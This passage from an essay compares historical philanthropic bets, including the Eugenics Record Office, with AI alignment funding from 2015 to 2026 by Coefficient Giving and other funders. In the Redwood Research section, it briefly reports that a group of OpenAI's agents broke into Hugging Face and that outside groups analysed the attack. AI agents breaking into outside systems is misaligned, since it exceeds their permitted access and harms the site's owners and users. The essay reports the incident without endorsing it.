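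Some of the errors were not visible at the start. Some human traits, such as blood groups, do follow simple rules of inheritance, and in 1910 a biologist could reasonably hope that many others would too, so Harriman's scientific bet was defensible at the time. It was much harder to defend by 1918, when Carnegie took over the Office. Allen cites the zoologist Herbert Jennings, who argued in the 1920s that most knowledgeable geneticists had given up the idea of one gene for each trait 10 to 15 years earlier.

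Much of the cruelty was visible from the beginning. By about 1910, four states already had eugenic sterilisation laws, which they applied to people who could not refuse. A donor could have asked then what the Office's findings would be used for, even though nobody could have foreseen what Nazi Germany would do in the name of eugenics.

In *Statement on Eugenics Research* (2020), Carnegie's president, Eric Isaacs, apologised for the institution's role in eugenics and wrote that its researchers had the "expressed support" of mainstream American science. Allen stresses how many scientists objected. Both are right, since eugenics also had many eminent supporters. Harvard's president helped lead a group that lobbied for immigration limits on eugenic grounds, and in 1934 Weaver was still promising the Rockefeller trustees a genetics that could breed better men. Counting endorsements would have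 reassured a donor much more than asking geneticists whether the data were sound.

Scientific oversight could have supplied that check, but it was weak. A few years after the Office opened, the New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors* reported that the Office was getting a board of scientists. According to Lombardo, one of the first members was the Harvard psychiatrist Elmer Southard, who also chaired the eugenics section of a breeders' association. People like him could judge whether the Office was serving eugenics well but were unlikely to ask whether eugenics deserved the money.

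### How the money stopped

Harriman's endowment discouraged Carnegie from ending its support. Carnegie had accepted the endowment as a trust, and its income paid for so much of the work that the closing accounts describe Carnegie's own net cost as "very small". Officials looking for savings therefore had little reason to examine the work. Carnegie also seems to have had no rule requiring a review or specifying which findings would end its support.

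Carnegie eventually sent outside scientists to examine the Office. Allen dates their visits to 1930 and 1937. Isaacs puts the decisive review in 1935, which is probably right, because one of the reviewers, the geneticist L. C. Dunn, sent Carnegie's president his comments that July (*Letter (copy) from Dr. L. C. Dunn*, 1935). The committee found that the Office had recorded traits such as "sense of humor" and "holding a grudge", which only a person's close friends could know about. Even eye colour was nearly worthless as data when an untrained observer recorded it, according to a passage Allen quotes in *Flaws in Eugenics Research*. The committee also found that hardly any publications had used the records, and called the indexing system "futile". Dunn was kinder and described the archive as pioneering, but he thought university laboratories could probably get much the same results.

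In any year, a donor with no knowledge of genetics could have asked how many publications used the archive. The Office itself, however, valued the archive in its closing accounts at about a quarter of everything it had ever spent.

Carnegie kept funding the Office for more than four years after Dunn's letter. In 1936 Laughlin accepted an honorary degree from the University of Heidelberg in Nazi Germany, as USHMM's *Letter from Dr. Harry H. Laughlin to Dr. Carl Schneider* records. The president of the Eugenics Research Association, which was closely tied to the Office, had given a speech in Berlin that Time's *Praise for Nazis* called "warm, approving". Carnegie ended the funding on 31 December 1939. Allen thinks Davenport's retirement and Laughlin's failing health contributed to the decision. Some of the work continued until 1944.

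Four more years at the Office's average cost came to only about $140,000. The greater harm was that Carnegie's name stayed on the work. The National Park Service, in its history of the site, says the Office gave eugenics "institutional support and prestige", which a funder can provide for very little money.

Harvard's refusal of a eugenics bequest shows how a funder or university can refuse for the wrong reason. The surgeon J. Ewing Mears left Harvard about $60,000 to teach eugenics, particularly the surgical treatment of "defective and criminal classes". Two of Harvard's geneticists advised against taking the money if it obliged the university to promote sterilisation, and Harvard turned it down. Lombardo found that the university then assured another would-be donor that it had no general objection to teaching eugenics. Harvard had refused the bequest to protect its freedom to teach, without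 judging the science. Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia eventually got the money. A court required the college to report after five years on how it had spent the bequest, which would have caught embezzlement but not bad research.

McDonnell's five-year term was a better arrangement than Harriman's endowment because it would end without anyone having to admit failure. But it would end whatever the results, so a real discovery would have lost support just as surely as a fraud. Muehlhauser mentions no rule for ending support for cryonics or nanotechnology. Such a rule would be hard to write for cryonics as a whole, since its supporters expect revival only in the far future. A donor could still set one for a smaller claim, for example by ending support if the preservation of cooled brain tissue had not improved after five years. Muehlhauser doesn't mention a rule for bioethics either,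 although it soon became clear whether courts and medical schools wanted the work.

His best example of donors changing course comes from politics. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation on why conservative legal groups were doing badly. He argued that they were organised by region when the important fights were national, depended too much on local businesses, and spent their time on court briefs that were easy to count but had little effect. Many conservative foundations withdrew money from the activities Horowitz criticised, and by the 1990s they had moved it to groups that followed his advice.

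Horowitz could persuade these donors partly because he shared their goal. Heron, likewise, was a committed eugenicist who feared in 1913 that careless work would discredit the field, so Harriman had less reason to distrust him than to distrust an opponent. A donor to an immature field could fund a sympathetic critic from the first year. But such a critic may not question the field's goal. Heron saw that Davenport's data were bad and still wanted eugenics to succeed.

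## Alignment funding from 2015 to 2026

Open Philanthropy was already building a new field when it published Muehlhauser's study in 2017. It had made its first grant in 2015 for AI safety, a label that covers alignment and related work on security and policy. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. That one-year figure is nearly as much as Weaver's biology programme granted over 27 years, which was about $90 million, or over $1 billion at today's prices. People who know the field well still disagree about whether some of Coefficient's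 early bets helped.

### The Future of Life Institute and MIRI

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a small non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark. Open Philanthropy added about $1 million. The institute ran a peer-reviewed grant competition, partly to make AI safety respectable among computer scientists, many of whom thought it was science fiction. That summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, an average of roughly $190,000 each. There seems to be no systematic account of what the projects produced. The effort to interest eminent people in AI safety also helped lead to the creation of OpenAI, which Musk co-founded that December. Many of the people who had first warned about the risks of AI thought another laboratory racing to build it was close to the opposite of what they wanted.

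Eliezer Yudkowsky started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 under another name. Its researchers studied the mathematics of idealised agents, work now called agent foundations. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had known MIRI's arguments since 2007 but gave them little weight for years, partly because few people with relevant expertise endorsed them. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000, largely as a reward for MIRI's past help to the field. *Timeline of AI safety* records 2017 funding of $3.75 million for MIRI and $30 million for OpenAI. University groups received almost $10 million that year, so MIRI received about 9% of the combined total.

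Daniel Dewey, then an Open Philanthropy programme officer, argued in 2017 that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers and so would do little to attract new people. This reasoning is sensible if the goal is to enlarge the field, but it also let researchers who mostly did not yet take AI risk seriously decide which work on that risk deserved money.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, criticizes the decision in a series of posts called *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). He thinks Karnofsky sized his grants by the recipients' prestige, and that MIRI's early warnings were strong evidence that it understood the problem. As a result, he argues, MIRI became a small niche in a field it had founded. Ngo now works on agent foundations himself and admits that readers may see his argument as self-serving.

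Wei Dai, an early member of the same online community, replied that MIRI was then planning to build a safe superintelligence with a very small team, so a larger grant would have paid for that attempt. Ngo answered that the plan would have failed harmlessly because its first step was to work out the theory.

Money was probably not MIRI's main constraint. People who had grown rich from cryptocurrency also gave to it in 2017. In 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. A mathematician credited with one of the early results in agent foundations now doubts that the subject has much to do with the systems companies are building. Ngo's case is better as an argument about recruitment. If Open Philanthropy had treated theory as a central part of the field in 2016, more young mathematicians might have tried it, and somebody outside MIRI might have had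 a better idea.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years as a bet on influence, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of the benefit would come from the partnership, not from the work the money paid for. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

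The $30 million contribution was 3% of the $1 billion in pledges OpenAI had announced, but about 23% of the roughly $133 million that donors reportedly paid in.

Ngo's account of what followed centres on two projects. In the first, Christiano, Amodei and others trained language models on people's preferences between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. In the second, WebGPT, several researchers who had joined OpenAI to work on alignment taught a model to look things up online. According to Ngo, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code. ChatGPT's launch in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

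Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without human feedback, and that avoiding the method would have led to slower progress at first and more abrupt progress later. Ngo finds the first claim hard to reconcile with the comparison between the two models, and says people can use the second kind of argument to excuse speeding up almost anything. He charges that a community set out to advance alignment ahead of capabilities, did the reverse, and never held anyone responsible, though he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

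A reply, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, doubts that the community had a better option. Before 2024 its members had few experiments to support their warnings, and theoretical arguments rarely persuade researchers who are getting good results by other means. They also had too few allies inside the companies. When OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, much of the staff took his side and he stayed. Other readers offered the simpler explanation that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment. If so, almost any strategy that drew talented people to the subject would have had a similar result.

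The grant money probably did little to speed OpenAI up, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. It seems fairer to judge the grant by the influence it was meant to buy. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board for a few years, and there is little public evidence that this changed what OpenAI did. The grant looks like a failure by that standard, though outsiders seldom learn what a director has prevented.

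### Grants that look better

Coefficient prefers to cite a much smaller bet, the $250,000 it gave in 2019 to a summer programme that some students connected with Stanford were running as a side project. That grew into the programme now called MATS. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security.

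This is good evidence that the field grew but weaker evidence of counterfactual impact, because MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, and many of those it admits would have entered the field another way. Coefficient also chose the example after seeing how it turned out. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses that his wife works there.

Redwood Research, a laboratory that helped develop AI control, is a stronger case. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the attack. Berger said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is judging his own grants, but it is hard to name who else would have paid, because AI companies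 had little reason to create independent investigators and governments were slow to do so.

Researchers still disagree about which agendas deserved the money. In a discussion on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said that interpretability had "probably" been "pretty bad" for the field overall, because its researchers could have done something more useful, but he approved of the theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Shlegeris is not a neutral judge, since Redwood competes with interpretability for staff and grants. His complaint still matters because interpretability would be one of the field's great successes if judged by its number of researchers or papers.

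### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the FTX Future Fund with colleagues in February 2022. The fund covered AI, pandemics and other long-term risks, and said it might give away as much as $1 billion that year. It made grants quickly and gave about a hundred outsiders their own budgets to make grants with, because it thought they would find good projects its small staff would miss.

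FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some people had already left jobs or hired staff because of those promises. Others had already spent their grants and had to worry that FTX's creditors would demand the money back. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The FTX Future Fund collapsed after about nine months because all its money depended on one volatile company. Fast decisions and regranting did not cause the collapse, so it is weak evidence against either. Nine months is also too short to judge the fund's choice of research. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) reported that effective altruists, whose movement Bankman-Fried had championed, were still reckoning with his fall while they waited for tens of billions of dollars from AI companies'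 share sales.

### How much money there is

Published totals for alignment funding differ mainly because they cover different things. Coefficient gave $157 million to technical safety research in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. Its figure of $351 million also includes security and field-building. Its publicly recorded AI-related grants total about $400 million, probably because they include policy work. Its widely quoted total of over $1 billion for 2025 covers every cause, including malaria and farm animals.

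Commitments can also exceed spending. In 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient counts each grant in full when it approves it, these two add more than $138 million to the year's commitments but about $58 million to a year's spending.

The estimates below are rough and date from the middle of 2026. They count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through each other.

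| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
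| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

On these figures, Coefficient's share would fall from about three-quarters of the total to a little over half. But much of the new money may not go to alignment, because the OpenAI Foundation supports safety through a programme on "AI resilience" that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Christiano joined the foundation's board in September.

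The growth surprised even the funders. In March 2026, Berger warned in a letter that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But in August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### How Coefficient chooses

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This is slightly more than Coefficient's technical team gave in 2025 through more than 200 grants, and about 43 times what MIRI got in 2017. Resolution says its founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

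Resolution is betting on theory because AI can now run experiments faster than people can decide which ones are worth running. Resolution's founders think that even a partial proof could show which directions are promising and so let them automate more of the work.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Both conditions test whether Resolution can use the money, apparently without testing whether its theory has predicted anything. Coefficient is the only funder at first, so the people who made the original grant will also largely decide whether to continue funding. Resolution says it wants to raise money from a mix of sources once it has shown some success.

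Coefficient approved a smaller grant, an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after their first conversation, which shows how fast it now moves. Tsimerman, who has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, plans an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Like Delbrück, he had proved his ability in a mature field, but a Fields Medal does not show that he knows which mathematics would make an AI system safe.

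Coefficient has also cut the number of people who must agree to a grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Suppose each person independently has a 30% chance of rejecting a good but unusual proposal and a 50% chance of rejecting a bad one. If three people must agree, 34% of the good proposals and 13% of the bad ones get through. If two must agree, 49% and 25% do. Going from three people to two therefore increases the number of good grants by about 43% and doubles the number of bad ones. This is worthwhile if most applications are good or if bad grants merely waste money, but not if a bad grant can do harm, as Ngo thinks the OpenAI grant did.

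Views about timelines affect these choices too. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across a range of dates. Berger acknowledges in his letter that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had. Critics think Open Philanthropy's long timelines distorted its grants. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* disagreed. One of Open Philanthropy's reports put the median date about 30 years away, but the participant said this made little difference to technical grants, because people nearly always prefer to act on the shorter timelines. That may be true of which projects it chose, but it is less convincing about how much it spent in total, since Coefficient has increased its spending about sixfold in two years and gives shorter timelines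 as one of its main reasons.

### Recommenders, regrantors and governments

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mostly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has several recommenders evaluate the same applications separately, and they don't have to agree. Each estimates how valuable the first dollars to an applicant would be and how quickly that value would fall as the grant grew. Software then calculates how each recommender would spend a share of the money, and the donors decide how large each share should be.

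If three recommenders each give a conventional project 6 out of 10, and give an unusual project 10, 2 and 2, a panel that averages scores would rate the conventional project at 6 and the unusual one at 4.7. Under the fund's process, the recommender who gave the unusual project 10 can spend a third of the money on it whatever the others think. This partly addresses the problem of mixed panels in a field with rival schools. It would also let one credulous recommender pay for a laboratory like McDonnell's, though only with that recommender's share.

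Lightcone Commons has built a platform that uses the same process for many donors at once. It addresses a different problem, where two donors both want a project to go ahead but each hopes the other will pay. The platform calculates how to split the cost, and donors do not have to promise money in advance. It has decided its first round of grants, but it is too early to judge their results.

Regranting does not involve comparing proposals against each other. Manifund, an online platform, lets individuals with budgets make their own funding decisions, sometimes within days. It made about 234 grants in 2025, averaging roughly $26,000. A grant of that size can support one researcher for a few months while others find out whether the idea is any good. Regrantors tend to know the people they fund, which helps them judge character but shuts out strangers. Resolution will also have a small regranting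 budget, so some of Coefficient's money will reach researchers Coefficient did not pick.

Governments have also begun to fund alignment research. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (July 2025) launched a fund of over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* later named the first recipients and put the total at £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 per project. A state programme can continue after a donor loses interest, but this one is partly privately funded. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* promised it $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total if the £27 million includes it. OpenAI said it wanted to support conceptual approaches that researchers could pursue outside the leading companies.

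Berger told Smith that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Coefficient's money is now part of the reason, since its largest grant funds Resolution, an organisation whose founders include much of the team that ran the Alignment Project. They may achieve more at Resolution, but the field gains less than it would from $160 million of entirely new work, because some of these people were already working on alignment at public expense.

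### Too few grantmakers and founders

Coefficient says a lack of staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. In 2026 it told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had already described the same shortage, saying that its grantmaking was too limited by how many grantmakers it could hire. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

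Some outsiders find the shortage puzzling. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders serve for only a month or two and move millions of dollars, while several well-known safety groups say they could use more money than Coefficient gives them. Coefficient's grantmakers reply that some of these groups want a wider range of donors, some would use extra money in ways that don't meet Coefficient's standard, and others are waiting for a review. They also say that responding to applications is relatively quick, and that they spend much of their time identifying organisations that ought to exist and persuading people to start them.

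Founders are scarce for the same reason. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* asks people to start ambitious safety organisations around problems "that no one owns". Coefficient thinks many suitable founders now work at the leading AI companies, as do many of the people it would like to hire as grantmakers. Berger notes that some of them could earn millions of dollars a year there.

The third problem is how to tell whether a grant worked, which hiring more grantmakers would not solve. According to Berger's letter, by early 2025 technical safety no longer lacked "useful research paradigms" and mainly needed money and people. That is reasonable where benchmarks exist, but elsewhere a larger staff would mostly help Coefficient spend faster. The lack of agreed tests also affects what applicants propose. Braun, an interpretability researcher, complained that jobs and funding in the field are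 "biased against research ambition". A grantmaker with a hundred applications to read will find it easier to approve work whose results are easy to describe. The Resolution grant is an exception, but few applicants have Irving's record.

### Money from AI companies

Much of the next wave of funding will come from wealth created by AI companies. Berger's estimate of about $40 billion a year across all causes assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public and that the resulting donors give away 10% of their charitable assets annually. The estimate is more a calculation from someone else's model than a prediction. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger put the assets at perhaps $400 billion and stressed that both this figure and the 10% were highly uncertain.

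Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, suggested in the same discussion that the estimate could be far too high. Even among the rich, he said, giving has tended to be 1% to 1.5% a year. Private foundations are required to pay out only 5% a year, and donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction, have no minimum. On $400 billion, a 5% rate would produce $20 billion a year and a 1.5% rate would produce $6 billion. Berger replied that donor-advised funds pay out around 20% on average, but Reich pointed out that many accounts could still pay nothing for years. Reich said the estimate could also be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to spend before it does.

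The source of alignment funding may matter more to researchers than the amount. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative" of those companies' valuations. That is not quite true yet, since Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook. But Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both Moskovitz and Tallinn now have a lot invested in AI. If so, the growing number of donors protects the field less than it seems to, because their fortunes could all fall together.

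Chen asked several people with relevant knowledge how likely it was that the leading AI laboratories would lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One said that Claude had estimated 10% and that their own guess would have been higher. At 10%, the expected loss is only 8% of the money, but this average understates the danger to a research group, which could lose most of its donors at once, as the FTX grantees did. One reply to Chen was that money would matter less after such a crash because AI would be advancing more slowly. That is right for research meant to meet a near deadline, but a long theoretical programme would become more valuable if the deadline moved back, just when the crash cut off its funding. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so some donors who hold them can now sell and move the money into safer assets.

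The other worry is that one donor's opinions shape the field. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation stopped funding several smaller causes, including some that had helped alignment get started. Moskovitz explained that money had once felt almost unlimited and that they had wrongly assumed everything else was unlimited too. He was entitled to stop, but grantees in those areas had few other sources of funding. Ngo thinks the strength of the donor's views, which differed sharply from those of the field's founders, is a bigger problem than reliance on a single donor.

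In response, Berger points out that Coefficient raised more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, about a fifth of its total for all causes. He says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its bets across many possible futures. His letter warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", and he expects well under half of the new AI donors to follow the advice of existing groups like his. When Smith mentioned the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it definitely was not and had no personal stake in the rivalry between the companies.

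Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents gives him some support, because a group that relies on Coefficient's money examined a serious failure at a leading company. But OpenAI asked for that investigation, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of executives at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. The evidence of independence would be much stronger if a Coefficient grantee published something that badly damaged Anthropic and then had its grant renewed.

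## What the cases share and how far they can be trusted

Coefficient Giving has been funding AI safety for eleven years. Weaver was at the same stage in 1943, ten years before the discovery of DNA's structure, when his programme was still justified largely by its promise. The table below compares the older bets with the one still under way. Its last column grades the evidence that the funder changed what happened, not how well the field did.

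| Case | Choice of people | Choice of problem | Time horizon | Concentration | Exit | Result | Evidence that the funder mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller, molecular biology | Officers sought them out | Weaver's idea, narrowed by budget cuts | Three-year grants, often renewed, over 19 years | High | Planned, as government and industry arrived | Lasting tools and trained people | Moderate: it sped up a change already under way |
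| Macy conferences | Members proposed people they knew | Feedback in animals and machines | Seven years | Small sums, one circle | The series ended and left no degree courses | Wide influence, no lasting discipline | Weak |
| Dartmouth workshop | Organisers invited them | The organisers' seven topics | One summer | Tiny grant | Military money followed | A name and some contacts | Weak |
| Guggenheim aeronautics fund | Mostly universities that already taught the subject | Obstacles to civil flying | Four years | About half to six universities | Promised at the start | Lasting schools, blind flying | Moderate |
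| Goddard's rockets | Lindbergh's recommendation | Goddard decided | About twelve years, with a gap | One man | War work | Sound ideas that few engineers learned from | Strong for his own work, weak for rocketry |
| McCormick and the pill | Sanger's introduction | The donor decided | Seven years to approval | Mostly one laboratory | Drug companies sold the product | A working pill with an undetected danger | Fairly strong: probably several years sooner |
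| HHMI | Panels of senior scientists | Investigators decide | Seven years, renewable | Few people, many subjects | Two-year phase-out for individuals | More highly cited papers | Best measured, but selection may explain part of it |
| Bioethics | New institutes hired them | Moral problems in medicine | A decade or more | Several donors | Medical schools adopted the courses | An established field | Moderate |
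| Cryonics and nanotechnology | Enthusiasts | The founders' visions | Open-ended | Unclear | No known rule | Little growth | Weak: the claims may have failed anyway |
| McDonnell's psychic laboratory | An interested physicist | The donor's enthusiasm | Five years | One laboratory | Fixed term | No effect under strict controls | Strong that it created the laboratory |
| Eugenics Record Office | Davenport approached the donor | Inheritance of human traits | 29 years | One office | Late, after outside reviews | Growth, bad science and harm | Moderate: it lent prestige to an existing movement |
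| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Programme officers | Several agendas | Mostly six months to three years | About three-quarters of the field's money in 2025 | None announced | Fast growth, agreed tests for some faults | Good for a few small groups, weak for the field |

### Patterns and their exceptions

Several bets went well because someone who understood the work could act on their own judgement. Weaver could back Delbrück for years, and McCormick, who had a biology degree, could pay for a trial without asking a committee. Eugenics is an exception. Davenport was a trained biologist with wide discretion and a generous donor, but his science was among the worst in the table. HHMI relies heavily on panels and has the best statistical evidence of any funder here. Discretion helps when the person who has it judges well, and histories of philanthropy mostly describe people who judged well.

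Instruments and methods from more mature sciences were safer to fund than theories, though a borrowed method helps only if researchers can tell when it is giving wrong answers. Biologists kept using the ultracentrifuge after they gave up Svedberg's theory of proteins, and Doolittle's blind flight combined devices that others had already developed. Davenport also borrowed a method, but he applied Mendel's rules of inheritance, which worked well for peas, to "feeblemindedness", which nobody could measure.

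Fields also lasted when young people could make a living in them. Kohler describes a new generation of biochemists in the late 1930s, many of them from the Rockefeller programme, who combined organic chemistry with isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. Cybernetics offered few jobs in America, and the field broke up. However, eugenics also had paid field workers and college courses, so careers can sustain a mistaken field too.

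Weaver and the Guggenheims could stop funding their fields because someone else was ready to pay. HHMI is the exception, since it still funds the kind of research it has funded for decades, although the much larger NIH also funds that research. But governments and companies prefer fields that already work, so finding a funder to take over may be more a sign of a field's success than a cause of it.

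In Kohler's account, the Foundation's ideal investment was a field that had some past success and obvious potential, could show results without huge sums, and did not already have so much money that more would add little. Hormone research in 1953 fitted this description almost perfectly, but a donor who followed these criteria that year would have passed over artificial neurons, the idea behind today's AI.

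None of these patterns is strong evidence by itself, because with twelve varied cases and seven things to compare, a reader who searched long enough could find support for almost any policy.

### The bets nobody wrote about

Historians write more about large successes than about ordinary failures, which can make a policy look wise even if it made no difference on average. Suppose 200 foundations each have $10 million for immature fields, and every field has a 10% chance of flourishing. Half of the foundations put everything into one field, and the other half give $1 million to each of ten fields. About ten of the foundations that concentrate their money will pick a field that flourishes, and the other ninety will back only failures. The foundations that spread their money will have an average of $1 million each in fields that flourish. Each group therefore puts about $100 million of its $1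 billion into successful fields.

Suppose historians write only about foundations that put at least $5 million into fields that flourished. They will write about the ten lucky concentrators. A foundation that spread its money would qualify only if at least five of its ten fields flourished, which happens about once in 600 tries, so there is only a 15% chance that historians will write about even one of the hundred such foundations. Readers of these histories will conclude that great funders concentrate, although the two policies did equally well per dollar.

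FreakTakes' *Turning risk appetite into impact* draws that conclusion from Weaver's career. It argues that the new AI donors can afford several Weavers at once "but not enough to diversify their way to Weaver", though a footnote concedes that $1 billion a year might be enough in cheaper subjects. The advice could still be right, because some fields may need a large sum before anything works, in which case my example's equal odds would be wrong. But we can't tell from Weaver's success without knowing how many officers bet on one field and lost.

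Cari Tuna made a more careful argument in an interview with Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy. She said the research behind the pill and the Green Revolution had looked speculative at the time, and that a portfolio with one such success would be extraordinary even if its other bets failed. That is true, but a donor also needs to know how often such bets succeed, which a list of successes can't show. If a success is worth 100 times its cost, a portfolio with a 5% success rate returns five dollars for each dollar spent, while one with a 0.5% rate loses half its money.

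### Hindsight and luck

People also tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, as the management scholar Jerker Denrell says in a 2004 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business. If serious clots had affected one user in 200 each year instead of one in 2,000, Searle's trial data should have included about four cases. Historians might now describe McCormick as a rich amateur who rushed a dangerous drug into healthy women, although she would have made the same decisions on the same information.

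Two successes can still be luck. If each programme has a one-in-ten chance, one in a hundred officers who run two programmes will succeed at both by chance, and foundations have employed many officers. FreakTakes cites Weaver's record in crops and computing as evidence against luck, but the computing evidence is also mixed. FreakTakes credits him with the Dartmouth grant, which he had doubted the Foundation should make. His book with Claude Shannon on the theory of communication is better evidence that he saw computing's importance early.

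### Karnofsky's hundred successes

In *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, reviewed a casebook of 100 of the "highest-achieving" American foundation projects since 1900. He found 14 of them especially impressive, many in medical research and health care. These included nine of the 22 cases from before 1950 but only five of the 78 later ones, or about 41% of the older cases and 6% of the newer ones.

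He suggested that doing good had become more crowded, since American government spending on health rose from 0.92% of GDP in 1950 to 7.06% in 2009. Survivorship bias could produce the same gap, because a project from the 1920s had to stay admired for decades to get into the book, whereas a recent one could get in while still fashionable.

Karnofsky thought the funders in the casebook had chosen good causes, but few of their strategies looked clever or crucial to him. His intuition was that "the choice of sector is the most important choice a funder makes". He called his notes loose impressions and complained that the casebook left out failures. This omission seriously weakens his own conclusion. Suppose foundations had tried 1,000 medical projects, of which ten succeeded, and 50 projects in another sector, of which two succeeded. The casebook would contain five times as many medical successes,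 though the other sector had four times the success rate. It would also leave out funders who chose a good sector and then spent badly, whose failures would be evidence that strategy matters.

The rocket experiments suggest that strategy matters, since Malina's group achieved more than Goddard with far less money. Karnofsky may still be right that no strategy can succeed in a bad field, as cryonics perhaps shows. But Kohler concludes that the Foundation's choice of fields was largely historically contingent, depending on Weaver's preferences and his reading of current science. If Karnofsky and Kohler are both right, much of Weaver's success came from a decision that could easily have gone another way.

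### Funders as their own historians

Karnofsky also complained that foundations publish very little of substance about whether their work had any effect. The accounts that they and their admirers do publish tend to be generous. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* credits the Foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly", and the Rockefeller Foundation tells other funders that Weaver succeeded in launching it. The Rockefeller Archive Center wrote that progress "shot forward at a lightning pace" in an account for an exhibition on the Foundation's first hundred years. Weaver's own 1936 report was much less flattering because he wrote it for trustees who could question him.

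Scientists also have reasons to embellish the history. García Deister cites Abir-Am's argument that prize-winners and official spokesmen had increasingly taken it upon themselves to define molecular biology's origins and heroes. Beadle's count of Nobel laureates and Coefficient Giving's choice of MATS as an example both came from interested parties.

The failures in the table are also unusual. People remember the Eugenics Record Office because it did great harm and McDonnell's laboratory because two teenagers fooled it. Historians have little to write about when honest, competent researchers work on a question for fifteen years without useful results, but this more ordinary failure is probably the most likely one for an alignment agenda.

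### How long a field takes to stand alone

A better test would record the same facts about each field, including fields that struggled. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried this with ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing and AI. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and expertise without relying on a small group of people or funders. For each year, from 1920 to 2020 for most fields, they recorded whether each of 29 factors was present, such as an early prototype or a prestigious advocate.

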